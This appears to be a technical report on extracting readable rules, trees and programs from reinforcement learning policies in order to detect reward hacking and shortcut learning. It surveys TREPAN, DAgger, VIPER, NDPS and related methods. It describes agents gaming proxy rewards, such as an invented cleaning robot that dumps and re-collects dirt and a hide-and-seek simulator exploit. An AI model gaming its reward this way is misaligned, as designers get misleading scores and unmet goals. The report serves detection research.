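# Extracting Symbolic Rules from Learned Policies to Detect Reward Hacking

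## Reward hacking, policies and readable rules

Rule extraction approximates a trained neural network with something a person can read, such as a decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a short program. Researchers took it up in the 1990s for networks that classify things, such as heart patients or stretches of DNA, and later applied it to networks that act, such as those that play video games. One hope is that it will help people detect reward hacking, in which a system that learns from a score earns a high one in a way its designers did not intend. Nobody can see this by looking at the network, which is a very long table of numbers, but a person might see it in a short list of rules.

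### States, actions, rewards and trees

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program called the agent observes a state (a description of its situation), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Then the situation changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the function that maps each state to an action. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Formal treatments are more general. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far and assigns a probability to each action, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The simpler definitions are enough for nearly everything that follows.

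Designers usually want something that is hard to compute. For example, it takes judgement to decide whether a house is clean, but a robot vacuum can measure how much dirt has passed through its nozzle. So designers train the agent on a proxy reward, which stands in for what they want. The true reward is the number they would use if they could measure it.

In most current systems the policy is a neural network, but it can also be a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the state. A reader starts at the top, answers a question such as "is the ball higher than the paddle?", and follows the matching branch to the next question until they reach a leaf, which names an action. Each path from the top to a leaf is an if-then rule. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) includes a rule from the video game Skiing,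 in which the tree steers right when the signed horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is above 15 pixels.

That rule is readable because "distance to the left flag" is a symbolic feature, a named quantity that means something to a person. A tree that tested the brightness of single pixels would be useless to read. Most trees test one feature at a time, but an oblique tree combines several in one test, such as "ball height minus paddle height", and so can need far fewer branches. In rule extraction, the trained network is called the teacher (many papers say "oracle" or "expert"). Researchers fit a tree, rule list or program to imitate the teacher, and the result is called the extracted policy.

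### Reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high proxy reward by behaviour that fails the intended goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

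J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner when clean. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores one point and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores zero, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it omits only the kitchen, whose single point can make the true returns tie but can't reverse their order, so this proxy is safe.

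Safe proxies are rare when all stochastic policies are allowed. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their second theorem, which covers finite sets of policies. In the corrected version, a useful safe proxy always exists for such a set, except in one degenerate arrangement. Designers who train a neural network should still assume that their proxy is hackable, but this does not tell them whether the trained policy exploits it.

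The definition also gives no threshold for judging whether a single policy is hacking, since it describes a pair of rewards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy optimised for the proxy as hacking if its true return is lower than that of some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task.

A policy's score alone does not show whether it is hacking its reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt, a disposal bin and a simple sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 layouts. The policy that hid the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and disposed of nothing, while the honest policy averaged 23.9 and disposed of 3.6 patches.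 A network trained on the sensor's reward then reached 23 without delivering any dirt to the bin, and a designer who watched only the sensor would have had no reason to suspect a problem. This was one network on one fixed layout, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Sometimes the fault lies in the environment instead of the reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, describe agents that learned to surf on boxes while playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The reward for finding the hiders was reasonable, but the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not standing on the ground. Such cases count as reward hacking below, as do the exploits that researchers have found in Atari games and language models.

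### Shortcuts

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 points for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles but mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end, apparently because they had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

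This failure is usually called goal misgeneralization. Behind it is the policy's reliance on a feature that correlates with the right one in training but may not later. This report calls that reliance a "shortcut". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When paired instead with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward.

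Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Delfosse and colleagues use "misalignment" for a shortcut in one Atari game and "unaligned behavior" for the result of a badly chosen reward in another. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list goal misgeneralization among the terms "synonymous or closely related" to reward hacking. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, treat the two as separate problems.

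Extracted rules may reveal shortcuts more readily than reward hacks. A shortcut is defined by which feature the policy relies on, and rules name features. If the coin never appears in the rules for a CoinRun agent, the reader has good reason to suspect a shortcut. Identifying a reward hack requires knowing what the policy's actions bring about, which the rules do not state.

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always beside the end wall, so a rule that tests for the coin and a rule that tests for the wall give the same action throughout training. Rules fitted only to those levels could therefore test for the coin even if the network relies on the wall.

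### An invented cleaning robot

The robot in this example is invented, but it resembles earlier examples. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum cleaner that maximises the amount of dirt it cleans up by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that creates work for itself to earn more reward.

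A room has four squares, with five units of dirt on each. The designers pay the robot one point for every unit it picks up. At each step it can vacuum up one unit, move to the next square, or empty its bin onto the floor where it stands. The bin has space for all the dirt in the room, and an episode lasts 60 steps. Suppose somebody has trained a network on this task and extracted the following policy:

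- If there is dirt under the robot, vacuum.
- If the floor under the robot is clean and the bin holds dirt, empty the bin.
- If the floor under the robot is clean and the bin is empty, move to the next square.

The looping robot starts on a dirty square, picks up five units of dirt in five steps, dumps them on the sixth and repeats. It completes ten rounds in the episode and earns 50 points. A tidy robot, which moves on whenever the floor beneath it is clean, can earn only 20 because the room contains 20 units. The looping robot removes no dirt overall, since it dumps everything it picks up and never touches the other 15 units. The two policies meet Skalse and colleagues' condition because switching from tidy to looping raises the proxy return from 20 to 50 but lowers the amount of dirt removed from 20 to zero.

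The emptying rule exposes the exploit to a reader who expects a cleaner to empty its bin when the bin is full, because the rule tests for a clean floor instead. But the rule gives only the features that the policy tests and the action that it chooses. The reader must already know that the robot's hardware drops the dirt back on the floor. If every square had a chute that carried the dirt out of the house, the same three rules would describe an excellent cleaner that empties its bin more often than it needs to. The rules also don't include what the designers wanted. If engineers had set up the task to wear out the bin's hinge, the loop would be the correct behavior.

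Watching the robot for a minute would reveal its habit without any need to read rules. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), a paper on human feedback for robots, describes a robot with much the same habit and notes that a measure of its progress on the task would easily expose it. That is true for a robot this simple. The case for reading rules would have to rest on exploits that are rare, or that begin only in a state nobody thought to test.

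### Fidelity, return and readability

All of this assumes that the extracted rules match the network. Fidelity is the share of tested states in which the rules choose the same action as the network. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, distinguished fidelity from accuracy, which is agreement with the right answer.

Extracted rules can have high fidelity and still miss the rule that reveals the exploit. Suppose the extraction had missed the emptying rule and produced the policy "vacuum if there is dirt, otherwise move." Over the looping robot's 60 steps, this policy would agree with the robot's on the 50 vacuuming steps and disagree on the 10 emptying steps, so fidelity would be 83 percent. With 99 units of dirt on each square and a long enough episode, fidelity would be 99 percent, even though the rules would still omit the exploit.

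Fidelity also depends on which states are tested. Suppose the tidy copy runs the original room by itself, and we compare each of its actions with what the teacher would have done. They agree on the 20 vacuuming steps. At the other 40, the floor is clean and the bin holds dirt, so the teacher would empty it, and fidelity drops to 33 percent. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, separates these measures and suggests that researchers might also test selected states of special interest. One natural choice is critical states, where a wrong action loses much of the remaining return.

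Many researchers also report the return that the extracted policy earns when it runs in the teacher's place, but this doesn't measure how faithfully the policy describes the teacher. The tidy copy earns 20 points to the teacher's 50, yet it is a much better policy by the designers' own standards. It would be the better replacement for the network, but someone inspecting it would learn nothing about what the network is doing and might be wrongly reassured. Bewley argues more generally that a copy that outperforms its teacher is a bad result for inspection, because it may hide the teacher's limitations.

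Readability is harder to quantify. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and instead counted the nodes and symbols in a tree. By that standard, the tidy copy, with two rules, is more readable than the faithful version, with three. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) show participants a game state and the extracted policy and ask which action the agent would take. This test is closer to what readability means, but a person could predict every action of the looping robot by applying one rule at a time and never notice that the floor stays dirty.

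A reader who already suspects the bin will pick out the emptying rule in seconds. Finding an exploit without being told about it is harder, and the evidence has to show whether readers can do that.

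## Extracting rules from classifiers: TREPAN and other early methods

Early rule extraction dealt with classifiers, networks that assign each input to a category. A policy that picks from a short list of actions is also a classifier, with actions as its categories, so the methods and their weaknesses carry over to policies.

In the 1990s, some researchers extracted rules from a neural network by examining its weights and writing rules for one unit at a time. Others treated the network as a black box, feeding it inputs, recording its outputs and fitting rules to the results.

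### Reading the weights

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and, roughly speaking, switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. This makes a single unit easy to turn into rules. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with five on-or-off inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. If inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off, the total is at least 10 whatever the other inputs do. A search through all such combinations finds three rules. The unit switches on if:

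- inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on;
- inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off;
- inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off.

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented an algorithm of this kind, called KT, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. If the network has hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, the search extracts rules for each hidden unit and then expresses the output in terms of the hidden units.

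An input can appear in a rule as on, as off or not at all, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules. The sign of a weight shows whether its input can only help or only hinder, which cuts the number to 2ⁿ, still more than a million for 20 inputs. Fu limited the length of the rules to keep the search feasible.

The search also produces too many rules to read. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) applied its own version of the search to networks that recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Even with a cap on the number of rules per unit, it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. These rules agreed with the networks on 87 percent of the training examples, and closer agreement would have required many more rules.

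Much of this bulk was repetition. In the five-input example, the three rules together amount to "input 1 is on, and at least two of these conditions hold: input 2 on, input 3 on, input 5 off." Towell and Shavlik's own method, MofN, uses this pattern. It groups similar weights, replaces each group with its average, drops the groups that make no difference and writes one rule per unit in the form "at least m of these n conditions". It produced far fewer rules for the promoter networks, and those rules agreed with the networks 99 percent of the time. However, Towell and Shavlik had built those networks from hand-written rules, so each hidden unit started out with a name and a meaning. In an ordinary network, a hidden unit often means nothing by itself, so a rule that mentions "hidden unit 7" explains very little.

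In their results, the extracted rules concealed most of the networks' mistakes, which is a warning for anyone who wants to find flaws this way. The MofN rules agreed with a promoter network on 98 percent of the training examples it classified correctly, but on only 10 percent of those it got wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, the rules gave the right answer in the other 90 percent of those cases. The overall agreement figure barely reflects this because the networks made few mistakes on the training examples.

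### Proving that a rule holds

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents a way to check a rule against the network as a whole. The method uses the weights but doesn't need the hidden units to mean anything. To prove a rule of the form "if every input lies within these ranges, the class is C", it assumes the opposite, that some inputs lie within the ranges but give an output on the wrong side of the threshold. Each unit in the network then has a range of possible values. The method narrows these ranges layer by layer, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints. If any range becomes empty, no input to that network can break the rule.

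Craven's five-input unit is a simple example of this. Suppose that inputs 1 and 2 are on, input 5 is off and the unit stays off. Its total must then be 9 or less. But inputs 1 and 2 together contribute 10 and nothing else can subtract from that, so the unit cannot stay off under these conditions.

Thrun generated candidate rules by starting from single examples and gradually widening their ranges for as long as the proof still succeeded. He tested the method on a network that had learned how a robot arm moves, extracting rules for which joint angles keep the arm from hitting the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees. This rule covers 17.1 percent of all possible configurations, but most rules cover much less. The first 10 rules together cover 30.2 percent and the first 10,000 only 84.4 percent,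 because the rules get narrower as they approach the boundary between safe and unsafe. The check can also fail to confirm a true rule, because it analyses each layer separately, which makes it conservative.

Thrun doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description". The checker is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular behaviour and can write it as a rule, since without a suspicion to test they would have to read 10,000 rules.

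### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik gave up certainty that their description matched the network so that it could be short enough to read. They released the code for their program, TREPAN, which uses the network's outputs on inputs it supplies, not the network's weights, so it also works on classifiers that are not neural networks.

TREPAN first runs the network's training examples through the network and replaces the correct answers with the network's answers. If the network classifies a healthy patient as ill, the decision tree that TREPAN builds should too.

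TREPAN then generates enough extra examples to have at least 1,000 before it chooses a split. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data as the tree grows, because every split divides the examples between two branches. TREPAN draws a value for each feature from that feature's own distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node. Below a split for patients over 60, for instance, it would draw only ages above 60, while blood pressure would still follow the distribution for all patients. The network then labels the new examples.

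To decide where to grow the tree next, TREPAN gives each unfinished leaf a score:

reach × (1 − fidelity)

TREPAN scores each leaf by multiplying its reach by one minus its fidelity. Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40 percent of inputs and agrees with the network on 90 percent of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10 percent and agrees on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This helps a small tree match the network well overall, but it gives rare behaviour low priority. A leaf that receives one input in a thousand can't score more than 0.001, even if the tree is wrong about every one of them. If a network misbehaves only in a rare situation, TREPAN may well reach its size limit before it expands the leaf that covers that situation.

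Each split in the tree takes the "at least m of n" form. Craven's thesis includes a tree that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from their votes in 1984. Its top split classifies a member as a Democrat if they cast at least three of these six votes: yes on duty-free exports, yes on the MX missile, no on aid to El Salvador, no on education spending, yes on cutting back the Synfuels Corporation, and yes on the budget resolution. Members who cast fewer than three go on to further tests.

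Ordinary if-then rules would need 20 rules to express this one split, one for each way to choose three conditions out of six. A tree that tests one vote at a time would need 34 splits. TREPAN finds such a split by starting with the single condition that best separates the network's answers. It then adds conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the separation improves. For example, it could get from "1 of 1" to "3 of 6" by adding five conditions and raising m on two of those additions.

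TREPAN stops splitting a node when its sample shows, with high confidence, that the network gives the same answer for nearly all inputs reaching that node. Craven and Shavlik required 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of those inputs get the same answer. By the formula in Craven's thesis, this takes 52 examples with no exceptions. But if the network behaved differently on 1 percent of the inputs, a sample of 52 would include none of them about six times in ten. The thesis experiments used at least 10,000 examples per node, which makes such a miss very unlikely if the generated examples resemble real ones. The user also sets a limit on the size of the whole tree.

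### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik set that limit at 15 splits and tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting politicians' party from their votes. They compared it with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples held back from training.

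| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Splits, C4.5 | Splits, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The network had apparently learned something that C4.5 missed, and TREPAN recovered part of it.

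Because each task has only two possible answers, one can also calculate from these figures how many of the network's mistakes the tree repeated. The share of examples that both got wrong is half of (network error + tree error − disagreement). For heart disease this is half of (15.5 + 18.2 − 5.9), or 13.9 percent of examples, so the trees repeated about 90 percent of the networks' mistakes. The same calculation gives 83 percent for voting, 58 percent for protein coding and 40 percent for promoters. A person who read the promoter trees to find the networks' mistakes would have missed more than half of them, even though fidelity was 85.7 percent.

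A tree with few splits can still be hard to read. A protein-coding tree in Craven's thesis has two splits, but one of them tests whether at least 14 of 28 conditions hold, and many of those conditions are negative. Writing that split as ordinary if-then rules would take about 40 million rules. Craven and Shavlik also counted the symbols in each tree, and by that measure TREPAN's trees were larger than C4.5's on three of the four tasks.

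These early studies measured accuracy, fidelity and size, and in Thrun's case how much of the input space the rules covered. None looked for a flaw in a network's objective, though Craven listed validation among the reasons for wanting readable models. At least one dataset may have contained a shortcut. Towell and Shavlik took all 53 non-promoter examples from a single fragment of virus DNA about 1,500 letters long. Each example was 57 letters long, so many of them must have overlapped. A network could have scored well by learning to recognise that fragment instead of what a promoter looks like.

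### A network that ran elevators

Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that Crites and Barto had trained by reinforcement learning to control elevators in a simulated ten-storey building with four cars. The network outperformed the best hand-designed methods. It had to decide whether a car should stop at the next floor or continue, and the reward penalised the squared waiting times of passengers. It learned by Q-learning, estimating the future reward that each action would lead to, and the agent took the action with the higher estimate.

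Craven ran the network for 30 simulated hours and gave TREPAN the 16,623 recorded states and chosen actions as training examples. The resulting tree had only four splits, with 14 conditions. It agreed with the network in 89.4 percent of states in new runs with the same kind of traffic, where passengers only travelled down. With traffic in both directions, which was absent from the training examples, agreement was 90.8 and 91.9 percent. These figures would be more informative if Craven had reported how often the network chose each action, since a tree that always chooses "continue" might do quite well too.

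The disagreements were mostly in states where the network's estimates for stopping and continuing were almost equal. When the estimates strongly favored one action, the tree nearly always chose it too. Craven found something similar with a network that predicted exchange rates. The tree captured the large movements but had trouble with predictions close to zero.

This is reassuring if the aim is to reproduce the network's performance, but less so if it is to find reward hacking. The network estimates only the proxy reward, here the squared waiting times. Two actions can have equal estimates but differ greatly in something the designers forgot to include, such as energy use. A tree that is unreliable in states where this happens could hide the difference.

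The tree's top split is a curious rule. The car continues if at least one of three conditions holds, one of which is that it is at the highest floor where somebody is waiting. This might be a clever tactic, a fault in the network or an error by TREPAN, and the tree alone isn't enough to determine which. Craven's analysis covered the tree's size and fidelity but not whether its rules were a good way to run elevators.

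### Inputs that never occur

TREPAN draws each feature of a query separately, so it ignores how the features are related. In the elevator task, one feature records whether the car is at the highest floor with a waiting passenger, and others record how long ago somebody pressed the button on each floor. Separate draws can produce an input in which the car is on the third floor, that floor is marked as the highest with a waiting passenger, and somebody has been waiting on the ninth. When features are closely related, many of TREPAN's queries are inputs that never occur. The network still classifies these inputs, and TREPAN may use up splits describing those classifications.

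Craven measured the effect by switching off the generated examples. This made the trees clearly less faithful on three of six tasks (heart disease, promoters and a pronunciation task) and made little difference on two others. But on the diagnosis of faults in telephone lines, where many features are known to depend on one another, the trees became considerably more faithful. To reduce the problem, the thesis version of TREPAN already re-estimated the distributions from the training examples that reach each part of the tree, but this made almost no difference on any of the six tasks.

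For reinforcement learning, Craven suggested recording real states or generating them with a simulator. VIPER, a later method for extracting trees from policies, collects states by running policies in the environment.

But realistic states can't show which of two features a network relies on if the features always occur together, as the coin and the end wall do in the original CoinRun levels. If a network took "distance to coin" and "distance to wall" as separate inputs, TREPAN's unrealistic examples would include cases where the two distances differ, and the network's outputs would show which one it relied on. The real CoinRun agents take pixels as input, so someone would have to redraw the levels with the coin away from the wall to run the same test.

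## Extracting trees and programs from reinforcement learning agents

Craven measured how often the elevator tree agreed with the network, which is a weaker test than letting the tree run the elevators. If the tree sends an elevator past a waiting passenger, every later state changes, and the tree may soon face situations that never arose under the network's control. This doesn't happen when a tree diagnoses patients, because misdiagnosing one patient doesn't change who the next patient is.

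### How a copy drifts away from its teacher

The simplest way to copy a policy into a tree is to run the policy, record each state and the action taken, and fit the tree to the record. Suppose the tree gets 99 percent of these states right but never recovers from its first mistake, because the record doesn't show what to do after one. It then spends an average of about 37 steps off course in a 100-step episode and about 114 in a 200-step episode, roughly three times as many. A classifier with the same error rate would average one mistake per 100 cases, however many cases it classified.

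Real policies often recover, so this calculation is pessimistic. But Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) ran into the problem in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, when they extracted programs to drive a simulated racing car. A program might steer into a wall. The network it was copying never did, so the network's laps contained no examples of how to steer away from one. When the researchers used only those laps, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could complete a race on either of two tracks. When they added states from the programs' own driving, the search succeeded on both.

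### DAgger

The standard remedy is DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. Applied to trees, it works like this:

1. Run the teacher and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Run the tree and note the states it reaches. For each one, look up what the teacher would have done.
4. Add these states and actions to the record, fit a new tree to all of it, and go back to step 3.

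In step 3, the tree chooses the actions and the teacher only supplies the labels. Labeling is easy when the teacher is a neural network, since it can output an action for any state.

DAgger helps with the looping cleaning robot, whose tidy copy lacks the emptying rule. When the copy runs, DAgger adds to the record the 40 states in which the teacher would have emptied the bin. This raises the share of emptying examples from 17 to 42 percent, so the next tree is much less likely to miss the rule.

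DAgger collects only states that the teacher or one of the copies reaches. If an exploit begins in a state that none of them visits, the tree will contain it only by luck. DAgger also can't separate features that always occur together, such as the coin and the end wall in CoinRun.

### VIPER

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adds one step to DAgger. The whole algorithm is short:

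1. Start with an empty data set, and make the teacher the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for a fixed number of episodes, and label every state it reaches with the teacher's action.
3. Add these examples to the data set.
4. Draw a new training set from the data set at random, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight.
5. Fit a decision tree to the training set with CART, a standard tree-learning program, and make this tree the current policy.
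6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the best of the trees.

Step 4 is the new one. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the teacher's expected return from state s if it first takes action a and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is its expected return if it follows that policy from s onwards. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is how much expected return the teacher would lose by taking the worst action in s.

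Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole, and the agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up. In an invented example, 150 steps remain and the pole is tipping to the right. Pushing right saves it and earns 150 points, while pushing left lets it fall and earns 5. This state is critical and has a weight of 150 − 5 = 145. In another state, the pole is almost upright, and pushing right would earn 150 points while pushing left would earn 149. The wrong push does little harm here, and the state has a weight of 1.

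If the data set contains 10 critical states and 990 harmless ones, the critical states make up 1 percent of the data but about 59 percent of the training set that VIPER draws. A tree of limited size will then use most of its splits to get those states right.

Some teachers output only a probability for each action, so VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q. If the teacher chooses between two actions with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, the weight is about 4.6. With 60 and 40 percent, it is about 0.4. This weight measures how strongly the teacher prefers one action, not how much is at stake, and a teacher may strongly prefer one action even when the choice makes no difference to the outcome.

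VIPER's weighting can help or hinder a search for reward hacking. If an exploit accounts for much of the teacher's return, the states where it happens have high weights and the tree will probably reproduce it. But V and Q, like the elevator network's estimates, measure only the proxy reward. Suppose a cleaning robot is rewarded for collecting dirt and can save one step by knocking over a vase. That choice changes its return by at most a point, so VIPER will rarely sample the state, and the tree may steer the robot around the vase even though the network would knock it over.

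### How large the trees are

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the best possible score is 21. The teacher was a network that sees the screen. The tree received named quantities instead, such as the position and velocity of the ball and of its own paddle. This is how many nodes a tree needed to reach a given score:

| Pong score | VIPER | DAgger |
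|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

A tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves, with one if-then rule per leaf. Giving up one point out of 21 reduces the 385 rules to 64. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check automatically. A 769-node tree is small for that purpose, but it is a lot for a person to read without knowing what to look for.

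Other tasks needed much smaller or much larger trees. On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two actions) earned the maximum score. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 4,014 points to the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. That amounts to 4,879 rules, too many for a person to read.

The choice of features also limits what a tree can reveal. The feature list for Pong did not include the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not have tested the paddle's position even if the network relied on it.

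VIPER's advantage over DAgger may also be less general than the table suggests. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two sampling methods on the original Atari version of Pong and found that trees with the same number of nodes scored about the same on average. Kohler and colleagues offer three possible reasons: their teacher may not have estimated Q well, their trees could combine two features in one test, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also reports that, for small trees, simply distilling a trained network into a tree works about as well as VIPER.

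Distilling a network in this way can still fail badly. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) fitted ordinary trees to states and actions recorded from their best cart-pole agent. The agent scored 500, but the trees averaged 66.

### Programs that drive a car

A program can do some things that an ordinary decision tree can't, such as adding up the last few readings of a sensor. Verma, Murali and colleagues wrote a small programming language for policies, with numbers, arithmetic, if-then-else, a command that reads a sensor at a chosen moment in the past, and another that combines a series of readings, for instance into a sum. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), looks for a program in this language that imitates a trained network.

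Since the language allows far too many programs to search, the user also supplies a sketch, a template with gaps. For the racing car, the sketch said that the program should switch between PID controllers, which engineers have long used to hold a quantity near a target. The error is the target minus the current reading, and the controller's output is

c₁ × (current error) + c₂ × (sum of recent errors) + c₃ × (latest change in the error)

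The search had to find the constants, the targets and the conditions for switching. One program it found controls acceleration. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is within 0.001 units of the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The constants are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases. A reader can easily see that the program uses only two of the 29 available sensors, which would be hard to tell from a network's weights, but it is less obvious how the car will behave in a bend.

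NDPS begins by driving a lap with the network and recording the sensor readings. It generates a pool of programs that imitate the network on these readings, lets each of them drive, and keeps the one that earns the most reward. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. Drive a lap with the current program, and add the readings to the record along with what the network would have done.
2. Generate programs with a similar structure to the current one, trying shorter ones first, and tune their constants.
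3. Keep the program whose outputs are closest to the network's over the whole record.
4. Let it drive, and stop if it earns no more reward than the last one.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so two policies will almost never choose exactly the same action. NDPS therefore adds up the differences between their outputs instead of measuring fidelity as the share of matching actions.

Both the network and the sketch mattered. The search failed on both tracks without the sketch. When it had no network to imitate, it found a program for the easier track that took more than two minutes per lap, compared with 61.6 seconds for the full method's program and 54.3 seconds for the network. On the harder track, the full method's program took 2 minutes 39 seconds and the network took 1 minute 50 seconds.

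NDPS uses imitation to find a program that drives well, and Verma and colleagues say that matching the network is not the goal. On the easier track, the program's steering varied less than a quarter as much as the network's. They also tested each policy on tracks it had not trained on, four in total. The network crashed on all of them, while the program finished every one. Like the tidy copy of the cleaning robot, the program may be the better policy, but it does not reveal the network's jerky steering or its crashes.

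### PROPEL

If no short program can imitate how the network drives, the closest one may drive badly. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by changing the teacher during training. Its method, PROPEL, alternates between two steps.

In the first step, PROPEL adds a neural network to the current program, so that the action in state s is

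h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

where π is the program, f is the network and λ is a small number that limits how far the network can move the action. PROPEL keeps the program fixed and trains the network by ordinary reinforcement learning, so f learns to correct the program's weaknesses. In the second step, called projection, PROPEL looks for a program that imitates the combination h as closely as possible, using a loop like DAgger's. This program replaces the old one and the cycle starts again.

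PROPEL's network always starts from behavior a program can produce and moves only slightly away from it, which makes the result easier to imitate. In the main experiments, the first program was a simple hand-written controller that never crashed but took more than five minutes to lap a track called G-Track. When the learned policies were programs, PROPEL's median lap there was 93.7 seconds and NDPS's was 108.3. When they were trees, PROPEL's was 78.3 seconds and VIPER's was 83.6. On a harder track, Ruudskogen, the networks that NDPS and VIPER copied crashed in 68 percent of training runs, and so did the copies. PROPEL's programs crashed in 16 percent.

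PROPEL is less useful for explaining an existing network, because its teacher exists only during training and changes in every round. The final policy is the program itself, which may still exploit its reward, but any exploit would be contained in the program's code.

### Oblique trees and Python

Suppose a policy should move the paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, and each can be at 100 heights. An oblique tree needs one test, "ball height minus paddle height is above zero", and two leaves. A tree that tests one feature at a time would need at least 199 leaves to get every case right, because it has to follow the diagonal boundary in horizontal and vertical steps.

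Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues' method, INTERPRETER, extracts oblique trees and turns them into Python programs. For Atari games it uses the coordinates of the objects on the screen, which another program reads from the game's memory. INTERPRETER proceeds as follows:

1. Remove features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that only moves up and down.
2. Add the difference between every pair of remaining features as a new feature.
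3. Collect states with DAgger, or with VIPER's weights if the teacher has an estimate of Q, and fit a tree with a limited number of leaves in each round.
4. Run the trees, choose the best one and write it out in Python, with an if-else statement for each test.
5. Merge branches that lead to the same action.

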